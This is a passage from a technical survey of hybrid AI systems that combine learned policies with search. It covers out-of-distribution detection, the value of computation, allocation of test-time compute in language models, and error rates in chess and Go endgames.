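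Confidence scores come from the model's output. The simplest is the highest probability that the model gives to any answer, and a low value is treated as a warning that the input may be unfamiliar. In a game-playing system that combines a learned policy with search, the equivalent warning is a prior that spreads probability evenly over many moves.

Feature distance uses the list of numbers e(x) that the network computes just before its output. In the common Mahalanobis method, μ_c is the average of these features for training examples of class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. The score is

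min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

which is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with less weight on directions in which the features normally vary a lot.

Ensembles use several networks, trained separately. If p_i is the list of probabilities from network i and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, their disagreement is

H(average of the p_i) − average of H(p_i).

Suppose there are two possible answers. If one network gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives 10% and 90%, their disagreement is 0.53 bits. It is zero if both give 50% and 50%, or if both give 99% to the same wrong answer, because their predictions match.

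Density models learn the probability p(x) of inputs and flag improbable ones. For example, a system could train a model to generate ordinary images and then measure how likely the model is to generate a given new image.

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

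### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that all four approaches measure something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. For example, a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only features that help with that task. Given a picture of an aeroplane, it may find some of the features that distinguish dogs from cats and be confident that the picture shows a dog.

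In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly. When the network was then shown dogs, its features for them overlapped almost completely with its features for cats, so the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of only 0.537. A detector that uses these features can't detect a difference that the network hasn't learned to represent.

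Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may not use the right ones. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using unfamiliar examples to choose the best features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that were best for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

Confidence scores often failed to flag unfamiliar images because the networks were confident about those too. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with confidence thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through. If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, a system with these error rates would fall back to search on 495 familiar and 40 unfamiliar inputs out of every 10,000, and it would miss the other 60 unfamiliar ones.

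Ensembles and similar methods have a different weakness. Their disagreement reflects how much the training data leave undecided, so it shrinks as the training set grows. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier with a standard approximation of this uncertainty, and found that adding data from the familiar classes made it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The extra data reduced the model's uncertainty about how to separate those classes, which doesn't help it recognise inputs that belong to none of them.

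Density models fail because they don't take into account where unfamiliar inputs lie. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and +2 the same score, although unfamiliar inputs are far more common at +2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that gives larger numbers higher scores reaches 0.92, but choosing it requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar inputs lie. In experiments with ImageNet features, Li and colleagues likewise found that detection steadily improved as they made a density model fit the familiar data less well.

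Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They also tested another common method, which trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad collection of outside images. This reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points.

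Some of these findings matter less for a hybrid than for OOD detection. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a confidence score flags a familiar image that fits several labels. Flagging such an image may be the right decision for a gate, because the policy is more likely to be wrong on it. Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs are much worse, because the gate then returns the wrong answer without searching.

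*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that some poor detector results come from faulty tests. On a collection of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The test had labelled memos as unfamiliar, although both the network and the detector had trained on them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard test pairs flagged only one, which is difficult for other reasons, so this mistake seems uncommon.

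With the mistake corrected, Balachandran's results support part of Li and colleagues' argument. In 19 settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors trained only on familiar inputs did worse. *VLA-Scope* found a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.945 for a detector trained on examples of changed scenes and 0.818 for one that measured distance from ordinary scenes. The networks often contain the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input, but a detector needs examples of such inputs to learn where in the network that information is.

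### Signals from the search itself

A hybrid can also compare what its parts produce. If p(a) is the prior for a move and π(a) is its share of the visits after a search, a standard measure of how far the search departed from the policy is

Σₐ π(a) · ln(π(a) / p(a)).

The measure is zero if the visits match the prior, and it grows when the search gives many visits to moves that had a low probability under the policy. In Leela's mate in two, the winning queen move had a prior of 16%. If almost all the visits go to that move, the measure is about 1.8.

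A large value shows that the search departed from the policy, but the search can still be wrong. In Plaskett's puzzle, Leela put 92.5% of its visits on a wrong move with a prior of 15.8%, which gives a value of about 1.6, nearly as high as in the mate in two. The winning move had a prior of 7.4% and received 7.4% of the visits, so it contributed nothing to the measure.

Another possible signal is a value estimate that changes as the search deepens. In the six-pile Nim position, the value network at first favoured a losing move, and a longer search corrected it. A program could extend its search when its estimates shift. But KataGo's estimates often barely moved until just before it lost the ring, and in a fortress the estimate can stay wrong for dozens of moves. A stable value may be correct, or the search may not yet have reached a position that reveals the error.

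For language models, the natural signal is disagreement among sampled answers. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, a few samples will usually differ. But if it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer 60% of the time. Longer reasoning can also remove a warning. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to factual questions that it had declined to answer with less reasoning.

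These signals become available only after some computation, so they are better for deciding whether to continue a search than whether to start one. There seem to be no published measurements of how well the gap between prior and search, or a changing value estimate, predicts errors on unfamiliar inputs. The closest evidence comes from robotics, where Zhao, Cho and colleagues built a gate that draws extra candidates when a robot's planned actions don't match its predicted images. Their results show that a mismatch can direct computation usefully, but not how many errors it misses.

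*VLA-Scope* directly tested failure prediction on 1,400 runs with changed scenes. Its predictor had an AUROC of 0.685 after ten actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. Evidence from the run therefore adds a lot to the information in the first images. Part of the improvement probably comes from runs that were already going wrong, and a warning is of limited use if the robot has already dropped the object. A search inside a model or a game tree has the advantage of being able to find a bad outcome before anything happens in the real world.

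### When every part makes the same mistake

All these comparisons depend on one part being right when another is wrong. Suppose a policy and a second judge are each right on 90% of inputs. If their errors are independent, the judge is right on 90% of the inputs the policy gets wrong, so disagreement reveals those errors. If the judge instead makes the same mistake as the policy on 90% of those inputs, disagreement reveals only 10% of the policy's errors, even though the judge's overall accuracy is the same. Tests on familiar inputs can't establish how much the errors will overlap on unfamiliar ones.

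AlphaZero's policy and value outputs are likely to share errors. They use mostly the same network layers and train on the same games, and the policy learns to imitate the search. If the shared layers represent a ring of stones as safe when it will be captured, the policy gives the attacking moves too little probability, the value estimate for the ring's owner is too high, and the search doesn't correct either error.

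A separately trained program is a better check. The adversary that beat KataGo rarely won against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, so they might recognise some of the positions that KataGo misjudges. But the win rates don't show how they would evaluate the same position, and Leela Zero also lost to a human who used the ring strategy. Zahavy and colleagues tested ten versions of AlphaZero trained to play differently, and on about 45% of the Penrose set, all ten failed to find the right answer after 100 million simulations.

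Rejectron deliberately looks for a rule that fits the training data but gives different answers from the trained model on the new inputs, whereas an ensemble relies on its members happening to learn different rules. Given a batch of ring positions, Rejectron could in principle find a network that matches KataGo on every training game but rates large rings as vulnerable, and then flag those positions. However, networks are so flexible that it could probably also find one that differs from KataGo on almost any new position. It would then flag nearly everything, and the hybrid would be back to searching every time.

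## How should a system decide how much to compute, and do current systems do it well?

A system should keep computing as long as the likely improvement in its decision justifies the extra computation. Language-model systems can approximate this rule on familiar kinds of problems, where some methods reduce computation by up to half. They do much worse on unfamiliar inputs, because estimating the improvement requires knowledge about the input that they usually lack.

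### The value of computation

Suppose that a system's current choice is worth 0.60 and that it has not yet analysed an alternative. There is a 20% chance that analysis will show the alternative to be worth 0.90, and an 80% chance that it will show it to be worth 0.40. Without analysis the system should keep its current choice, because the alternative is worth only 0.50 on average. With analysis it switches in the good case and stays put in the bad one, so the result is worth on average

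0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66.

Thinking is therefore worth 0.06 minus its cost. If the cost is 0.02, the system should think.

More generally, let mₐ be the expected value of action a given what the system knows now, and mₐ(Y) its expected value after a computation with result Y. The value of that computation is

E[maxₐ mₐ(Y)] − maxₐ mₐ − cost.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to work by Matheson and by Good in 1968. Russell and Wefald developed it into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, around the time of *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they define a computation's value as the expected improvement from doing it and then choosing later computations in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the steps.

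A computation has value only if it might change the choice, so the amount of information it yields is a poor guide to its value. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that picking the most informative computation can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. For example, suppose two moves differ in value by 0.001 and each is equally likely to be the better one. Finding out which is better yields one bit of information but improves the choice by only 0.0005 on average. The analysis in the first example yields only 0.72 bits but improves the choice by 0.06, which is 120 times as much. A gate that triggers search whenever the prior is evenly spread may therefore waste search on moves that are about equally good.

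The calculation depends on the system's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If an overconfident system puts the chance of the good case at 0.01 instead of 0.2, it values thinking at 0.003 and skips it. The system then loses 0.04 on average each time, and because it never does the analysis, it gets no evidence that its estimate was wrong. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) describes a similar effect in a decision about an algorithm for testing whether numbers are prime. If the person choosing believes the algorithm is probably bad, finding out whether it is good has little expected value.

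Wrong beliefs can also make a system compute too much. Tuisov proves that, apart from the time and resources it uses, a computation never makes the decision worse in expectation, since the system could always ignore the result. But that expectation is calculated from the system's own beliefs. In the Blocksworld tests, search lowered the success rate because it relied on misleading estimates from the network.

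### The cost of deciding whether to think

Estimating the value of a computation takes computation too, as does deciding whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. Tuisov notes that finding the best sequence of computations is generally as hard as the original search. Any practical system has to stop this regress with an approximation.

A common rule is to assume that the system will act after at most one more computation. Hay and colleagues point out that this rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. Suppose that a known move wins 70% of the time and that another move's win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. One simulated win would raise the estimate for the other move from 50% to 67%, which is still below 70%, so the one-step rule assigns the simulation no value. Two wins in a row would raise the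 estimate to 75%. This happens a third of the time, so a plan to run up to two simulations would raise the expected win rate by about 1.7 percentage points, not counting the computation used.

Search programs face the same difficulty when a move's merit appears only many moves later. In Plaskett's puzzle, almost no single visit to the winning move would have changed Leela's choice. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best possible rule would stop, so it can err only by stopping too early. They also prove that the best rule's average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost per step. In the first example, where the cost per step is 0.001, this limit is 60 steps.

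Monte Carlo tree search mostly leaves open how much to compute. The UCT rule selects which move to simulate next but doesn't determine when to stop. It comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which each trial earns a real reward, as on a slot machine. Simulating a bad-looking move takes no more computation than simulating a good-looking one, so Hay and colleagues argue that UCT explores moves with low estimates too little. The selection rules they derived from the value of computation did better than bandit-based rules in simple choice problems and in Go.

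Designers can also train a model to predict how much further computation will help. This model is itself an amortized policy with its own training regime, so on an unfamiliar input it may fail along with the policy whose answers it is supposed to help improve.

### Habit, planning and thinking time

Animals have a similar choice between a stored answer and a computed one. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, model it as a competition between two systems. The habit system stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards. The planning system searches a tree of each action's predicted consequences. They link habit to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, and planning to the prefrontal cortex.

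Much of their evidence comes from experiments with rats. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by feeding the rats beforehand, and watch whether they still press. Moderately trained rats press much less, which suggests planning, because only a planner takes account of which food the lever produces. Extensively trained rats keep pressing, which suggests habit.

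In the model, each system estimates the value of an action and the variance of that estimate, and the system with the smaller variance controls the action. Planning has the advantage early in training because a single new observation immediately affects its estimates for every action that leads to the observed situation. But each step of its search adds error, since the brain can't explore every path. With enough training, the stored value of the lever press becomes more certain than the computed one, and habit takes over. In simulations, planning kept control of collecting the food, which is one step from the reward, and of the lever press in a harder task with two actions and two foods. Both results match the experiments, although the evidence on collecting the food is weaker.

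The model predicts that unexpected changes in a task should favour planning, because they leave less relevant experience to learn from. This is close to falling back on search in unfamiliar situations. However, the switch can fail, as it does in the highly trained rats. Their stored value for pressing the lever was accurate until the food lost its appeal, but it does not reflect that change. The habit system's variance therefore stays low, and the habit system keeps control.

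Comparing variances also ignores how much effort planning takes and how much the decision matters. Daw and colleagues suggest an extension in which the brain searches part of the way and uses stored values from there, much as AlphaZero does with its value network. At each point it would weigh the expected benefit of searching further against the effort required.

People seem to think longer when thinking helps more. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million games. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish prefers after its shallowest search with the best move it finds at a depth of 15. They defined the benefit of computation as how much the deeper search's move improves the chance of winning over the shallow search's move, as judged by the deeper search. When this benefit rose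 from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games.

Thinking time followed the expected benefit even more closely. Players thought longer when several moves looked about equally good, even if their first choice turned out to be right, which is reasonable because they couldn't know that beforehand. Stronger players adjusted their time more to the expected benefit, though the difference was modest. The data came from ordinary games, where players have seen many similar positions, so they don't show whether people can tell that a truly unfamiliar position deserves more thought.

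### Dividing attempts among questions

A language-model system often has to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. As in repeated sampling, n attempts with a success rate of p solve a question with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so one more attempt adds

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

To solve as many questions as possible, the system should assign each attempt to the question for which this gain is largest.

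| Success rate per attempt | Gain from 1st attempt | Gain from 4th attempt | Gain from 16th attempt | Gain from 64th attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.0009 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.0014 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

Easy questions need only one or two attempts, and medium ones should get several. But a question with a 0.1% success rate should get its first attempt only after a question with a 5% success rate has had 77.

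The system doesn't know p in advance, so it needs an estimate. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained small predictors to estimate the gain from further attempts before the model writes any answer, using the language model's internal representation of the question. For mathematics, the researchers computed the training targets by sampling 128 answers to each training question and counting how many were right.

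On mathematics problems, with average budgets of at least eight attempts per question, this method matched equal division with 25% to 50% less computation. On programming problems it helped at small budgets, but at large ones the main version did worse than equal division. The model never solved about half of the programming problems. If the predictor gives such a problem a 1% success rate, the method ranks another attempt at it above an eleventh attempt at a problem with a 30% success rate. The predicted gain hardly falls with each failure, so the method can keep giving the problem more attempts for a long time. Damani and colleagues reduced this effect by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving every problem in a group the same budget.

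They also tested a router, which sends each question to either a low-compute method or a high-compute one. It matched the quality of the high-compute method while using it for only 50% to 75% of questions. Routing sometimes beat using the high-compute method every time, because the low-compute method gave better answers to some questions. However, the predictors were trained and tested on questions from the same collections, so these results only show how well the predictors work on familiar kinds of questions.

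*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate predictor. The model answers each question twice and stops if the answers agree. The remaining attempts are divided equally among the questions whose answers differ, and a majority vote picks each final answer. Across five open models and five sets of questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points over dividing attempts equally among all questions, mainly at small budgets of four to eight attempts per question.

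The rule treats agreement between attempts as proof that the answer is right, so it usually stops when the model keeps making the same mistake.

A learned verifier can also direct the computation. The system in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) chooses a reasoning method for each mathematics problem and generates ten solutions. A verifier scores each step, and the system uses the scores to drop weak lines of reasoning and pick the final answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.8% with a single direct answer to 65.4%. A single answer takes far less computation, so only part of the gain comes from better allocation. The gain was smaller at the hardest of the five difficulty levels, where Bilal and colleagues say the verifier was less reliable.

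### Giving up on the hardest inputs

It seems natural to give harder questions more attempts, but this can be a poor use of a limited budget. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, uses a standard formula for the best division when the success rates are known. Let r = −ln(1 − p), so that k attempts all fail with probability e^(−rk). The best number of attempts is

k = ln(r/λ) / r,

or zero if r is at most λ. Here λ acts as a price per attempt, which rises as the budget gets tighter. The table shows the result for λ = 0.01.

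| Success rate per attempt | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 5% | 32 |
| 2.7% | 37 |
| 1.5% | 27 |
| 1% | less than 1 |
| 0.5% | 0 |

The number of attempts rises as questions get harder, peaks at a success rate of about 2.7% and then quickly drops to zero. Near that drop, a small error in the estimated success rate can change the number from dozens to none. Unfamiliar questions are likely to be in this range or below it, because the policy tends to succeed less often on them.

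Giving up in this way maximizes the number of questions solved, which makes sense only if every question matters equally. If an unusual question is 100 times as important as an ordinary one, a first attempt at it with a 0.1% chance of success is worth as much as an attempt with a 10% chance on an ordinary question. A designer who wants a system to fall back on search in rare but dangerous situations therefore has to give those situations extra weight.

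Bae tested a published rule that gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. The rule used the true success rates, and the budget averaged 16 attempts per problem. The table compares the rule with the ideal division of attempts.

| Problems and model | Average success rate per attempt | Ideal gain over equal division | Share of that gain the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
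| Competition mathematics, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
| Programming contests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% |
| Competition mathematics, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| School mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

The rule works well when the model can solve most of the problems. But at a success rate of 1.3%, a 95% chance of solving a problem takes about 230 attempts. When most problems are that hard, nearly all of them reach the cap, so the attempts are divided almost equally. Bae surveyed 221 papers on allocating computation in language models and found at least 13 that give the hardest inputs the most attempts. Those papers mostly test their methods in easier settings, where that policy is close to the best one.

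With an exact verifier, a system can stop working on a question as soon as it has solved it. The simplest policy gives the unsolved questions equal turns. Bae compared this with Thompson Sampling, which repeatedly draws a random plausible success rate for each unsolved question and tries the question with the highest draw. On the mathematics problems that were very hard for Pythia-1.4B, equal turns solved 14%. Thompson Sampling solved about 27%, but only when it started from a similar model's record on the same problems. Without such a record, none of the policies Bae tested beat equal turns by more than 0.3 points.

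A new question has no such record, and substitutes worked poorly. Gemini and Claude rated the problems' difficulty from the text, but their ratings correlated only weakly with what the Pythia models could solve (0.36 to 0.40) and improved the result by at most 1.7 points. For novel inputs, Bae recommends equal turns, which at least do no harm. Relying too much on past records can lower the score. On an easier set of problems, where equal turns solved 91%, Thompson Sampling solved 4.2 points fewer when given records from a larger model, because it withheld attempts from the few problems that needed them.

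The gains also depend on the verifier rejecting wrong answers. When it accepted 2% of them, Thompson Sampling's advantage on the hard problems fell by about 40%, and at 5% the advantage almost disappeared. Bae's experiments used open models with up to 70 billion parameters and some stored answers from older GPT models. It is unclear whether the effects are as large for the strongest reasoning models.

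A system can try to raise its success rate instead of giving up or repeating the same kind of attempt. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that solves the easy questions first, then retries the hard ones while showing the model solutions to similar questions. In a preliminary test on 198 difficult science questions, the model answered 75.8% correctly within two attempts with examples from similar questions, and 72.7% without. Within eight attempts, the figures were 87.9% and 85.9%.

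These figures count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which overstates the accuracy of both methods. If the questions had four answer options, as is usual for this test, eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time. The method also needs a way to tell which earlier answers were correct, and it probably helps least on questions unlike any the system has solved.

### Do reasoning models think longest where it helps?

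A reasoning model decides how much to compute each time it continues or ends its chain of thought. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues tested this with puzzles of varying size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answer more directly, for example DeepSeek's R1 with V3.

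On small puzzles, the direct models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models started to write less, although they still had tokens left.

The extra reasoning on small puzzles was clearly wasteful, but writing less on large ones is harder to judge. By Bae's reasoning, stopping early on a hopeless problem is right, provided that the system admits it has no answer. But the Tower of Hanoi wasn't hopeless in principle, because repeating a simple procedure solves it at any size.

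*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes that the results show a fundamental limit on reasoning. It argues that the tests did not separate reasoning from the ability to write long answers, included some puzzles with no solution, and used solution length to measure difficulty. According to its human co-author, the language model Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

The Tower of Hanoi shows the effect of length. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would write a perfect solution for ten disks about 36% of the time and for fifteen disks practically never, even though its accuracy per move is the same. A short program that generates the moves would be a better answer, and writing it takes little reasoning however many disks there are.

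The *Comment* interprets the results as a sign that models are partly aware of how much they can write. If so, cutting an answer short may be sensible. But the length of a chain of thought can't by itself show why it ended, because a model may also stop early due to a length limit in its training, as in the experiments by Setlur and colleagues. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are out of date.

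The best amount of thinking first rises with difficulty and then falls, so a model shouldn't be judged by whether it thinks longest on the hardest problems. A fairer test would measure accuracy on the same problem at several reasoning lengths and check whether the model stops near the length where accuracy stops improving. By that test, most of the extra reasoning at o4-mini's highest setting was wasted on the factual questions described earlier.

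Settings like this leave the decision to the user, while a router makes it automatically by choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Both the user and the router have to estimate how useful the reasoning will be before seeing its result. A router can learn to do this from past requests, but it may still send an unfamiliar request to the fast model if the request looks easy.

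## How close does the hybrid come to the intractable ideal?

Where researchers can compute perfect play, a hybrid often comes very close to it. In some chess endgames, it errs in fewer than one position in 10,000. But on certain Go problems, it keeps choosing a losing move no matter how long it searches. General guarantees exist only for systems that detect their own failures or hedge against them, and hedging involves a tradeoff.

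### Chess endgames with exact answers

Perfect play is out of reach for chess as a whole, but it is known for endgames with up to seven pieces, where tablebases store the exact outcome of every position. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller used tablebases to check Leela's moves in three- and four-piece endgames, counting the kings. They tested every position in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake if it gave up a win or turned a draw into a loss. The weak network in the table had received only 60 updates since random play.

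| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes, weak policy alone | Weak, with 400 simulations | Mistakes, strong policy alone | Strong, with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |

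With a pawn on each side, search reduced the strong network's error rate from 0.44% to 0.009%. The error rates for larger searches imply about 130 mistakes with 800 simulations and about 50 with 1,600.

Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by decision depth, which for a winning position is the total number of moves by both players until checkmate with best play. With a queen against a rook, the policy erred most often at the depths with the fewest positions, and the other four-piece endgames showed a similar pattern. Such positions were probably also rare in training, although the researchers did not count them there. Search corrected every policy mistake at shallow depths, near the end of the game, even at those where the policy was inaccurate. All the remaining mistakes were at greater depths.

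Small searches sometimes replaced the policy's correct move with a worse one. In one pawn ending, the policy gave the winning move a prior of 35.6% and a drawing move 34.8%, but the value network rated the drawing move higher. Leela chose the drawing move with searches of up to 1,600 simulations. After about 2,200, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on Leela played the winning move. In another position, both the policy and the value network favoured a drawing move, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to correct them.

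Five-piece endgames are among the simplest in chess. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested Leela without search on samples of these endgames. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, it made mistakes in 3.4% of winning positions. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) report that some five-piece endgames are far too hard for even the strongest Leela network with deep search.

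### Go endgames that search does not solve

Beating every opponent doesn't show that a program plays perfectly. Husna and Müller cite awari, a board game played with seeds. Its two top programs seemed almost perfect until researchers solved the game and found that one program played a correct move in only 82% of cases and the other in 87%.

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 composed Go endgames in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. An exact solver can solve such problems, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long, because safe stones divide the board into separate fights. The solver analyses each fight completely, then uses combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games made up of independent parts, to decide where to play next.

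KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and in 74% with 100 visits. More search helped at first, but the success rate then declined as the searches grew towards 102,400 visits. A weaker network improved steadily from 40% to about 60%. Each problem accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so chance may explain part of the decline, but even the largest searches left several problems unsolved.

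In one of them, only one move wins. KataGo suggested three different losing moves, depending on how long it searched, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to one of them. It never gave any move, including the winning one, as much as a 40% chance of winning. In another problem, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It rated the two moves about equally highly, so it had little basis for choosing between them during the extra visits.

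Husna and Müller found that KataGo often made mistakes in endgames with long corridors of similar value, playing a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. They tested it on 125 easier positions in which the solver could identify the most valuable local move. Without search, KataGo kept the win in 92.6% of them but found the most valuable move in only 82.4%. Self-play probably does little to teach it such small differences, because they seldom decide a game.

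Small error rates add up over a game. KataGo chose a winning move 98.3% of the time with 100 visits on a set of 126 easier endgames. At that rate, a player who needs six correct moves in a row finds them all about 90% of the time. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the endgames it played out from this set against the exact solver.

The solver succeeds because, unlike KataGo's search, it uses the fact that the fights in these positions don't affect each other. If ten fights each have 1,000 possible sequences of play, the solver examines 10,000 sequences. A search that treats the board as a whole has 10³⁰ combinations to consider, before counting the different orders in which the players can switch between fights.

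### Trading training for search

In the chess endgames, both training and search reduced mistakes. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well one can replace the other in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the best ones scored about evenly against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

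On the 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength. This trade-off held until there was no search left to remove. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, and suggests this is because a search has to improve the answer for only one position.

The exchange rate gives a rough rule for dividing compute between training and search. Suppose training uses compute T and all the searches over the program's lifetime use S. Ten times as much training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute only if S is more than about ten times T. A rare kind of input accounts for little of S, which favours searching when it arrives over training for it in advance, provided the search works on it. Jones tested networks only on the board size they had trained on, with trees of at most 512 nodes, so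 the exchange rate may be very different on unfamiliar positions.

Jones also found that the minimum training compute for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. On the 9 × 9 board, almost perfect play took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about six days and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years.

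Before a program reached perfect play, doubling its compute let it beat an equally trained rival about two thirds of the time. Jones points out that the same result follows if each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

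### Heuristics that admit failure

Most problems have no tablebase against which to check a program's errors. A fast method can still be part of a fully reliable system if it detects the inputs it can't solve. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, call such a method an errorless heuristic. On inputs drawn from a given distribution, it returns either the correct answer or "don't know", the latter with probability at most δ. An error-prone heuristic always returns an answer but is wrong with probability up to δ. Both run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n.

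An errorless heuristic combines well with brute force. Suppose a problem has n yes-or-no variables, so that trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. If the system does this only when the heuristic returns "don't know", its average cost is at most about

poly(n) + δ · 2ⁿ,

where poly(n) is the heuristic's own running time. With n = 40, brute force takes about 1.1 trillion steps. If δ is one in a million, it adds only about 1.1 million steps to the average, and the answer is always correct. With n = 60 and the same δ, it adds more than a trillion, so larger problems need a much smaller δ.

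If the inputs change and δ rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the average running time for n = 40 rises to about 11 billion steps. The answers remain correct as long as the heuristic is errorless on the new inputs, but the definition of an errorless heuristic guarantees this only for inputs that the original distribution could produce. An error-prone heuristic would give wrong answers 1% of the time, and nothing would trigger the brute-force search. The only general protection would be to run that search on every input, which would take 1.1 trillion steps each time.

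Before resorting to brute force, the system can use an errorless heuristic scheme, which Bogdanov and Trevisan also describe. Such a scheme can reach any chosen δ in time polynomial in n/δ, so the system can start with δ = 1/2 and keep halving it until it gets an answer. If each attempt takes n/δ steps, every new round takes twice as long as the last but is at most half as likely to be needed, so it adds at most 2n steps to the average. With 40 variables and all inputs equally likely, the average is at most about 3,300 steps. If the time grows faster than this as δ shrinks, a few very hard inputs can dominate the average.

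Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that such a scheme exists exactly when some always-correct algorithm rarely takes very long. More precisely, the probability that it takes at least T steps must be at most

p(n) / T^ε

for some polynomial p and some constant ε above zero. The algorithm may take exponential time on a few inputs, provided that longer running times are correspondingly rarer.

A learned policy is normally an error-prone heuristic, but an exact verifier can turn many of its errors into "don't know". If the policy outputs "no solution" for a satisfiability problem, however, there may be no short proof to check, so a wrong answer can go unnoticed.

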